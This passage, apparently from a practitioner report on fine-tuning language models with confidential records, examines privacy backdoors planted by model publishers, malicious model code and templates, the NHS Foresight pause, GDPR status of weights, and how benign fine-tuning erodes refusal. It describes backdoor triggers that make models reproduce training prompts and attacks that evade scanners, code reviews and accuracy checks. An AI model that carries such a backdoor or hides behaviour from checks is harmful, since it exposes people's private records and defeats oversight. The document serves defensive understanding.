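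An attacker who didn't know the prompts' opening words tried common ones from public datasets and collected 2,000 outputs for each word that seemed to work. The 50 most common words covered the openings of 88.5% of the general prompts and 96.4% of the finance set. In the best of these runs, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the prompts word for word, or about 3,800 of the 5,000. An attacker who knew every opening word, and how many prompts began with each, recovered 94.9% from the largest model but needed about a million outputs.

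Limiting queries would therefore expose less data, but an attacker can do serious damage with far fewer queries. With 15,000 outputs, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the prompts from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The same instruction recovered 9.1% from a fine-tuned model without the backdoor, so some prompts may leak even if the starting model's publisher is honest. However, both datasets are public, so the starting models may already have been trained on some of the prompts.

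The experiment used no confidential records. Case files are usually longer than these prompts and more similar to one another, which could make them harder to recover in full. But the models' errors mostly came near the beginning of a prompt, so a model that gets the beginning of a real record right may well reproduce the rest correctly.

### Why the backdoor survives and shifts to new data

The backdoor gives the attacker what the free samples in Toronto lacked, a way to make the model start writing a memorized record.

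A chat model processes a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's part from the assistant's. If the training program scores the model's predictions of the prompts, the model learns to predict what users write, including the private prompts. In normal use it writes only the assistant's part, so it seldom produces them. The publisher has trained the model to respond to a secret instruction by writing in the assistant's part what it would have predicted in the user's part.

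The shortcut contains no fixed text, so when fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about prompts, the backdoor's output changes too. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's next-word probabilities in the two parts after the word "Please". The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

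Fine-tuning leaves the shortcut largely intact because the secret instruction looks nothing like the institution's prompts. Other kinds of backdoor can survive too. The one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so a normal performance check would have missed the backdoor.

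### The setting that makes the attack possible

The attack works only if the program scores the prompts as well as the answers. When the team excluded prompts from the loss, the average match ratio for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for the model without a backdoor, whose training did score prompts. Excluding prompts is therefore worthwhile even if the institution trusts the model's publisher, but it doesn't protect personal details in the answers.

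The team trained its models with TRL, a free program from Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing open-weight models. Version 0.15.1, which the team used, scored all the text by default. In version 1.12.0, the default depends on how the office stores its data, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*.

| Format of the training data | What TRL scores by default |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer in separate fields | The answer only |
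| Chat conversations stored as a list of messages | The whole conversation, unless someone turns on `assistant_only_loss` |
| Plain text | All of it |

The rule for separate fields already appears in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.20.0. But an office can lose this protection without noticing if it uses TRL's formatting function to join separate prompt and answer fields, because the program then treats the result as plain text and scores both.

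Medical projects that follow published examples can pick up the riskier setting, which trains the model on prompts as well as answers. In *MedGemma finetuning*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked why the example notebook for Google's open-weight medical model did this. The reply was that the notebook followed TRL's default. A contributor to a Hugging Face forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, recommends checking which tokens the program actually scores. If they include any part of a prompt, the setting is wrong, regardless of what is in the configuration file.

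### Why the other defences fell short

An institution could check for a backdoor by asking the fine-tuned model, in the institution's own words, to repeat prompts from its training data. When the team tried this on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, a reworded request recovered 26.7% of the prompts from the version with the backdoor and 4.6% from the version without it. The higher rate would be good grounds for suspicion. The team then trained another backdoor with a meaningless string of letters as its trigger. The trigger recovered 35.9% of the prompts, but the plain request recovered only 6.2%. The check can expose a careless publisher, but passing it doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

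Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning doesn't prove it is safe either. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave well when tested and become harmful only after the user fine-tunes them.

Training for longer made the leak worse. The match ratio generally rose over ten passes through the data, levelling off after seven or eight, because the model memorized more of the prompts while the backdoor stayed in place. Using an adapter didn't help, despite its advantage against other attacks. The average match ratio was 30.6% with an adapter and 29.8% with full training on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and 40.0% with an adapter and 43.3% with full training on the larger Llama model. Storing the finished model at 8 bits per weight made no useful difference.

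The team also added 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. The larger Llama model then refused 11.9% of the extraction requests, up from 1.8%, but the attacker could ask more often and discard the refusals.

Differential privacy did stop the extraction when the team tested it on the larger Llama model with 5,000 maths problems. At epsilon 4, the average match ratio fell from 50.9% to 0.9%, but accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 1.2%. Even at epsilon 100, where the formal guarantee is almost worthless, the match ratio was only 1.3% and accuracy was 4.6%. Training also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these drawbacks make the method impractical. One maths task is weak evidence for that, since the loss of accuracy in Munich ranged from slight to severe depending on the dataset.

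Researchers are also trying to detect backdoors by examining a model's weights. Microsoft presented groundwork for a scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner cannot repair a model, so the main option after a warning is to discard it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) can often recover part of a trigger by comparing a suspect model with a trusted one. An attacker who knows the method can evade it, and an office that distrusts the original publisher may have no trusted version to compare with the suspect model.

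### Other ways to build the trap

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, had already shown that tampered weights can store training examples. Their "data traps" use a basic property of neural networks. A simple unit in a network computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input, w the unit's weights and b a single added number. When an input activates the unit, training changes w in proportion to g·x and b in proportion to g, where g measures how strongly h affects the loss. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the input itself. Feng and Tramèr designed units that switch off after capturing one input, so that later training doesn't overwrite it.

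Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, an early language model. To recover text, the attacker needed the fine-tuned weights, but an attacker limited to queries could still determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data. The traps made the models less accurate. The study covered only models that sort inputs into categories, and the text and image models were trained in full, without adapters. Feng and Tramèr also showed that a tampered model can leak nearly as much as differential privacy allows. An office that doesn't trust the model's publisher therefore can't assume from the Tsinghua result at epsilon 100 that a high epsilon will protect it.

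Later work removed some of these limits. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) reports an attack that recovered 59% to 79% of the training examples from language models in federated learning and also worked with adapters.

Some models come with their own program code, where a dishonest publisher can also hide an attack. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. During fine-tuning, their code finds strings such as passwords and identity numbers and trains the model to return them on request. The attack recovered more than 98% of the invented secrets in each of three datasets, even on the assumption that the training computer had no internet connection. Neither four code-scanning tools nor 30 reviews by AI models flagged the code.

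Excluding prompts from the loss probably wouldn't stop this attack, because the code adds its own training examples. Differential privacy stopped it at epsilon 4, but the malicious code could switch that protection off. The simplest defence is not to run code supplied with a model. TRL doesn't run such code by default, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text models on Hugging Face won't work without it.

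For comparison, Li, Zhou and colleagues tried the Tsinghua method on the same secrets and recovered none. This suggests that the method works on ordinary sentences but not on random-looking numbers. However, their scoring also required a check code that only their own method trains the model to produce, which may partly explain why they recovered none.

### How much should an office worry?

No public report describes a publisher using a privacy backdoor against a real institution. This is only modestly reassuring, because the victim might see nothing except some strange requests in a log.

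A well-known company would risk its reputation by publishing such a model, but an anonymous account offering a free "legal assistant" has much less to lose. An intruder could also tamper with an honest publisher's files. In July 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into Hugging Face and steal internal credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

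The publisher also needs access to the finished model. If a school's assistant runs on an internal network and only staff can use it, an outside publisher cannot send it the secret instruction. Letting the model browse the web or send email may remove this protection, because *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored models that use such tools to send data out themselves.

If a fine-tuned model is used only inside the institution, a curious colleague who knows how a record begins is probably a more likely attacker than the starting model's publisher. The choice of publisher matters much more for a public chatbot trained on confidential prompts.

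### What a download can and cannot prove

Ordinary malware in model files is a proven danger. Older PyTorch model files often use Python's pickle format, which can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. The safetensors format avoids that problem because it stores only the weights and a description of them, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor trained into the weights.

Ollama and llama.cpp use another format, GGUF. It includes a chat template, a small program that converts a conversation into the model's input text. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3.27 million model repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a Windows program in the file, after the weights, and later changed the template so that the model's replies would include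 a request to run a command that launched the program. The scan checked for hidden data and malicious templates, so it could not have found a backdoor like the one in the Tsinghua experiment.

Fake copies of well-known models are another risk. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) describes a wave of fake Qwen2 models on Hugging Face, including a popular one that contained no model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that stole login credentials from anyone who allowed its code to run. Hugging Face removed it the same day, and the security company that found it knew of no real victims.

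A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps detect altered copies. With a modern method such as SHA-256, any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the code matches the one on the publisher's own site, the office has the file the publisher released. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, recommend that publishers provide checksums for this reason. A match with the code on an unknown re-uploader's page shows only that the file downloaded correctly.

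Even a match with the publisher's own checksum does not show that the publisher is honest, since a backdoored model has a valid checksum of its own. A checksum covers only the file it was calculated from, so the office also has to check any separate templates and code. If a volunteer has converted the model to GGUF, the new file will not match the original's checksum even if the conversion is harmless, so the office has to trust the volunteer too or convert the publisher's file itself.

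## The paused NHS Foresight model, and when trained weights count as personal data

In mid-2025 NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, paused a research model called Foresight, which was trained on the records of about 57 million people. Doctors' representatives objected because family doctors had supplied some of the records for Covid-19 research, and they had not known that researchers were training an AI model on them. Nobody reported a leak. The case also raises the question of whether data protection law applies to a model's weights, as well as to the original files, if the weights retain something about the people in the training data.

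### A model of medical histories

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chat model predicts the next word. Its tokens stand for coded events, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription, and for the passage of time. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, researchers can have the model continue the same history many times and count how often the event occurs. If 30 of 100 continuations include a hospital admission within a year, the estimated risk is 30%.

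The Foresight team borrowed the design of Meta's Llama but trained the model from scratch, so this was not fine-tuning, and whatever the weights contain came from NHS records. The project's own slides, in Ellershaw's *Foresight* (2025), describe a model of 243 million weights with the Llama architecture, a custom vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and random starting weights. Training took four days on eight graphics cards. The Observer's report, Ball's *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025), was therefore only partly right to describe Foresight as a project using Llama 2.

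NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports a dataset of more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Ellershaw's slides report about 8 billion, and a project poster, *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The team probably counted different versions of the dataset.

The records and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment, a closed system where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot remove them. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), which announced the pilot on 7 May, stated that the data were available for Covid-19 research and the model was restricted to that purpose.

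### Who had agreed to what

On 29 May 2025, a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England to ask for a pause in the Foresight project and recommend that it refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. General practitioners (GPs) are legally responsible for the records they hold, and the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, told Pulse that they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

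NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), it also defended the approvals, saying that the research took place under a data sharing agreement that an advisory group representing GPs had reviewed.

The campaign group medConfidential disputes that this was enough. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (medConfidential, 2025), cites minutes showing that the GP advisory group discussed the wider Covid-19 programme in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of it in the group's minutes. Both accounts could be true, since the group could have reviewed the agreement without hearing about a model later trained under it. According to medConfidential,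 a board at the charity Health Data Research UK approved individual projects within the programme. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025, and its own advisers then declined to support most of the projects waiting to start.

Foresight still appears to be on hold. NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, lists it as paused. The *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (NHS England, 2025) record only that advisers heard a spoken update in a confidential session. In September 2025 the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the information (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

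The main source for later events is medConfidential, a party to the dispute. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, published after August 2026, still describes the project as paused. It says the ICO found that the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used) was NHS England, not Health Data Research UK. It adds that a new legal Direction in 2026 allows wider use of the GP data, which could help future projects but doesn't settle whether Foresight had permission in 2023. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the investigation report doesn't seem to be public.

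The same group quotes a paper the researchers posted in August 2026. When the researchers lost access to the data, they had trained several versions of the model and run initial evaluations, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment.

Foresight had expert researchers, a closed computing environment and staff who checked every result before release. A small office will have none of these, and it can run into the same problem, because keeping data secure does not entitle the office to use it for a new purpose. Suppose a council asked tenants about their disabilities to find them suitable flats. If it later trains a letter-writing assistant on the answers, it has to justify the new use, even if the assistant stays on the council's own computers.

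A small body may also have nobody above it to share the responsibility. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, notes that each GP practice is the controller of its own patients' records and that its partners are ultimately legally accountable. A school or legal-aid office that decides to fine-tune a model on its files will usually be in a similar position. Its approval should name model training explicitly, because "service improvement" or "research" may not cover it.

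### How a history without names can identify someone

When King's College London announced Foresight, a government minister called the NHS's data "anonymised", while the researchers called them "de-identified". The two words mean different things in law. According to medConfidential, NHS England replaces each person's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code, or pseudonym. All the events in one person's history have the same code, so they remain linked.

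A mother of three could still be identified from the dates of her maternity care, which remain in the data although her children's birthdays have been removed. According to medConfidential, three such dates are almost certainly unique, and a rough calculation supports this. Foresight's records cover about 1,890 days, which gives more than a billion ways to choose three dates. Births have to be many months apart, but that still leaves several hundred million combinations, so few mothers who had three children in that period would share all three dates with another. A relative who knows the birthdays could therefore find her record in the dataset and read about an abortion or a stay in a psychiatric ward.

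Removing exact dates makes this harder but does not prevent it. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used US hospital records in which software had replaced dates with the intervals between events and grouped measurements into ten bands. They tested 600 patients with depression and found that each patient's history still began with a sequence that no one else in the training data shared.

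### Does the model reveal what the dataset contains?

Singling out a person in a dataset requires access to the dataset. Someone who has only the model must get it to reproduce that person's history, and researchers then have to determine whether the output was memorized from the patient's record or inferred from general medical patterns. For example, a prediction of insulin for a person with diabetes doesn't reveal anything from a particular record.

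*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for this problem. The researchers queried a model of structured health records, without looking at its weights, to check whether it could reconstruct a patient's history or disclose a sensitive fact, whether an attacker could tell that a patient was in the training data, and whether some patients were at greater risk than others. They varied how much the attacker already knew about the patient.

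MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* reports that the more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more likely the model was to leak information. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues that there is little risk of harm if an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, because anyone with that much protected data has little reason to attack a model. The team also considers revealing an HIV diagnosis or alcohol abuse more harmful than revealing a patient's age, and thinks people with unusual conditions may need stronger protection.

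Ghassemi's argument is persuasive when the attacker holds the whole record, but people inside an institution often hold only part of it. A laboratory technician may know a dozen test results and nothing about the patient's psychiatric history. Data stolen from one hospital could also supply facts for attacking another hospital's model. MIT News cites 747 breaches of health data in the United States in two years, each affecting more than 500 people. The risk is better judged by how much the attacker would learn beyond what they already had. In the tests by Ronaghi and colleagues, five facts from an appointment reminder were enough to expose passages from several of a patient's notes.

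Stibbe and colleagues, at Imperial College London, built on the MIT and Broad tests and found much less cause for concern in a large dataset. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the coded histories of 228,508 patients, then compared patients in the training data with held-out patients.

In the reconstruction test, the model was given up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and predicted the next 100. More context improved the predictions both for patients in the training data and for those outside it. At the two later stages of training, when the model was given at least 320 tokens, its predictions were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training data.

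For the disclosure test, the team took patients diagnosed with depression and gave the model just enough of each history to single the patient out. The model mentioned depression in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. For patients without the diagnosis, it did so in 11% to 12% of continuations. The model predicted depression only weakly from the medical pattern, and no better for patients it had trained on. The test could have missed some leaks, because the prompts were deliberately short and a diagnosis often came too late in the history for the continuation to reach it.

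For the third test, the team trained a second model after adding a canary, a random label of A or B, to the end of every history. The label can't be inferred from the rest of the history, so success above chance must come from memorization. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, or chance, for the others. Overall, the model had retained a little information from its training data, but it gave confident answers for very few people.

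Stibbe and colleagues then trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it badly overfitted. Its AUROC for the training patients was 1.000. They did this to confirm that their test could detect strong memorization, and no sensible office would train for so long. The result is still a warning against applying the reassuring figures to a small archive. One crude way to compare projects is to divide the number of trained weights by the number of people:

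| Training run | Trained weights | People | Weights per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 243 million | 57 million | 4 |
| Stibbe and colleagues, full dataset | 49.5 million | 228,508 | 217 |
| An office training an adapter on 2,000 people's files | 29 million | 2,000 | 14,500 |
| Stibbe and colleagues, overfitted model | 49.5 million, if the design was the same | 1,000 | 49,500 |

The office in the table is invented, and its adapter is the size estimated earlier for the clinical-note project. Foresight cannot have memorized the full histories of 57 million people in 243 million weights, but it could have memorized some of them, most likely those of unusual patients. The office's adapter has thousands of times more capacity per person. How much it memorizes depends on the training, so the office has to test its own model and cannot rely on results from a national one.

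Ronaghi and colleagues likewise regard their results as specific to their model and its notes. They released their code so that others can repeat the tests. An institution needs to supply only a list of search patterns for its standard phrases, so that the program does not count template text as a leak, but someone with programming experience would have to run the program.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

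The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. If a model is anonymous, an institution can keep, copy and share its weights without applying the GDPR to them. Otherwise, the weights need much the same legal treatment as the records the model was trained on.

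The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, when a model counts as anonymous. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else.

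The Board concluded that training does not always remove personal data. In its view, information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though the weights contain no separate record for each person. National regulators judge each model individually, using the documents the controller gives them. The Board does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

Some models are not anonymous because of what they are designed to do. The Board gives the example of a model built to answer questions about particular people using personal data from its training. A council builds such a model if it fine-tunes an assistant so that staff can ask what the council promised a named tenant. An assistant that only drafts letters in the council's style could in principle be anonymous, but the council would need evidence that it is.

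The Yale results make this hard to show for a model trained on real records. The Board also mentions membership inference, to which many fine-tuned models are vulnerable. An institution that trains on identifiable records should probably assume that the resulting weights are personal data. Removing identifying details first would strengthen its case that they are not, though removal is rarely complete.

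Ghassemi's view of realistic attackers fits the Board's phrase about means reasonably likely to be used, which excludes attacks that nobody could mount. But the legal test has no exception for disclosures that seem harmless, so a patient's age or home town is personal data if it relates to someone identifiable.

### The opposing view from Hamburg, and later changes

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a different conclusion in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a large language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, which do not themselves identify anyone, so storing the model is not processing personal data. On this view, people's rights of access and erasure apply to what users type into the system and what comes out, but not to the weights. The authority accepted that an organisation still needs a lawful basis to train on personal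 data.

This is a fair description of a typical weight, since no single number in a model contains information about Mrs Petrosyan. But the bytes of a compressed file are also unreadable until a program unpacks them. The Board's opinion argues that information can legally relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that software may be able to recover it. The Board has the better argument for a small model fine-tuned on case files, since extraction tests can reproduce their text. Hamburg's position is easier to defend for a general model trained on trillions of words in which a person's name appeared once.

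Later guidance has mostly followed the Board. France's regulator, the CNIL, recommended in July 2025 that organisations that consider their models anonymous test them for resistance to extraction and document the results. In the UK, the ICO's recent guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data, according to passages quoted by medConfidential. On that reading, Foresight's training records were personal data regardless of how the minister described them.

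In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. It held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, a set of weights could be anonymous for a distant university but personal data for the hospital that trained it and holds the patient list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data. An institution should check the definition in force before it relies on this argument. The change would help the institution less than it would help recipients, because the institution can usually identify the people in its own files.

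### What this means for an institution

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Fine-tuning on medical, safeguarding or legal files will usually meet that description. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* advises developers to keep evidence that a model is anonymous in this assessment or in a separate document, and notes that regulators do not always agree on what anonymous means.

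The institution also needs a legal basis for training. A private body, such as a legal-aid charity, may rely on its legitimate interests, but the Board expects it to show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. That could be difficult if retrieval would work, or if a few hundred invented examples would teach the model the house style. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they usually rely on a task set by law. Training on health data also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which the Board did not analyse in its opinion.

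If the weights are personal data, deleting a former client's file may not be enough to meet an erasure request, and the institution may also have to retrain the model. The right to erasure has limits. For example, a hospital may be legally required to keep a patient's record. But that requirement doesn't cover a copy of the record's contents in a model, so the hospital could still have to retrain. An office that didn't record whose files were used to train each version can't tell whether a request concerns the model.

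Unlawful training can also affect whether an institution may use a model later. If the weights still contain personal data, the Board leaves the effect on later use to a case-by-case judgement, and regulators can choose among several corrective measures. In the worst case, the institution could lose the model. If it can show that it made the model anonymous before using it, the unlawful training should not affect that later use.

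An institution should treat giving the weights to another organisation as giving it the records, unless it has good evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. This applies both to the starting model that an office downloads and to a fine-tuned model from a partner.

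In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA does not mention model weights. It allows a hospital to de-identify records either by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates about the patient more specific than a year, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A Foresight-style history with exact dates would not qualify under the first method. A cautious hospital would treat weights trained on identifiable records as protected health information and sign a business associate agreement with any contractor who handles them. HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so a school or legal-aid office is generally governed by other laws.

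The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them, but a small office that fine-tunes one is unlikely to count as a provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. An office that trains three times on 10,000 records of 1,000 tokens each uses 30 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that number. Computing power for a model of a given size grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the office is far below the threshold.

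Its duties as the builder of an AI system are separate. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which adds components such as a user interface, and regulates systems according to their use. A school that builds an assistant to grade pupils, or a council that builds one to decide who qualifies for benefits, may be the provider of a high-risk system even if it trained no model. An assistant that only edits the wording of letters is probably not high-risk, but that could change if staff start asking it who should be given a flat.

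## How harmless training data weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as what it remembers. Even training on ordinary questions and answers can partly undo what the publisher did to make the model refuse harmful requests. In some experiments refusal hardly changed, but in others a model that had refused nearly every harmful request went on to answer most of them.

### The 2023 experiment

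In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Each model went through the data once. For Llama 2, they updated all the weights, using the batch size and learning rate recommended in the official guide.

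The team then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as writing malware or committing fraud. GPT-4 acted as the judge and rated every answer from 1 to 5. The team counted an answer as harmful only if it received a 5. The share of harmful answers is the harmful-compliance rate:

R = (1/|H|) · Σ 1[the judge finds the answer to x harmful]

H is the set of test requests, |H| is their number, and the sum runs over every request x in H. The bracket counts as 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not, so 53 harmful answers to 330 requests give a rate of 16.1%. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when the person who trained the model meant no harm.

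| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The rates before training differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. The team kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts cannot explain the increases.

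Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those for which refusal weakened most. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more, while extra passes over the data did not always weaken it further.

### Newer models and adapters

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both released in 2024. They used the test requests from the 2023 study, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and averaged two runs. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, after training on Alpaca.

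| Training | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The alarming figures for full training came from harsh settings. The model went over the examples five times, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than in the main 2023 runs. Qi and colleagues had found that combining a higher learning rate with smaller batches was more damaging. Training on only 100 examples also lowered Llama's exam score by almost 14 points, a drop that staff might well notice.

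The adapter results are more relevant to a small institution. After training on 100 examples, both models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. After 5,000, Llama complied with 44.8% of them and its exam score had dropped by only about 3 points, while Qwen had barely changed. The longer run updated the adapter about 780 times, close to the roughly 870 updates in the clinical-note project described earlier. An ordinary office project is therefore long enough to seriously weaken refusal, but the outcome depends heavily on the starting model.

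A model that complies with no harmful requests in a safety test can still comply with many after further training on harmless data. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, after which neither complied with any harmful test request. They then trained an adapter for each copy on 5,000 Alpaca examples. After that, the first copy complied with 58.8% of the harmful requests and the second with 31.2%.

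Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much milder effect in *Safety Offset Learning*. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and had a judge rate its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average rose from 1.01 before training to 1.13 afterwards. The smaller dataset and the different test requests may both have contributed to the milder result.

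Measures of refusal also vary between papers. Some researchers search answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and count everything else as compliance. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* warns that this method misses refusals by fine-tuned models because training changes their style. The 2026 paper instead uses a language model to judge the answers. Comparing results before and after fine-tuning within one study is therefore more informative than comparing results between studies.

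### How refusal can fail while the knowledge behind it survives

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion at an earlier layer to see which words the model favours at that point. Guo and colleagues did this for harmful requests and calculated a margin:

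m = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In a safe version of Llama, refusal words scored higher than compliance words near the final layer, so the model started to refuse. After training on 100 ordinary examples, refusal words still gained score from layer to layer, but compliance words gained more and stayed ahead. The model still responded internally to the request as something to refuse, but that response no longer determined the answer.

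The team then copied the last layer's numbers from the safe version into the damaged one while both processed the same request. This restored 96.9% of the difference in the margin, but it is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. The last layer's numbers almost completely determine the scores, so copying them would restore the margin wherever the damage was. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which more strongly suggests that much of the damage was late in the model.

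Two simple repairs also support the idea that the underlying knowledge survives. Making the damaged models begin their answers with an apology such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without retraining. After the 100-example runs, further training on just ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero.

Other researchers had blamed weakened refusal on particular training examples that push the weights in a direction opposed to refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7% with one selection method, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples. Removing the conflicting examples may reduce the damage, but an office can't rely on it to keep refusal intact.

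In measurements on other models, some of the damage appears in earlier layers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined layer 13 of a Llama 2 model that others had fine-tuned on medical data. The internal signal associated with refusal was about a quarter weaker there than in the starting model, and almost all of the loss came from the layers before layer 13. Where the damage occurs may depend on the model and its training. In both studies, though, fine-tuning weakened or overrode refusal without erasing it, which is why relatively small repairs can work.

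### Case files about abuse, drugs and violence

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. If the training data pair such requests with helpful answers, the model becomes less likely to refuse them. Wang and colleagues found that this can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

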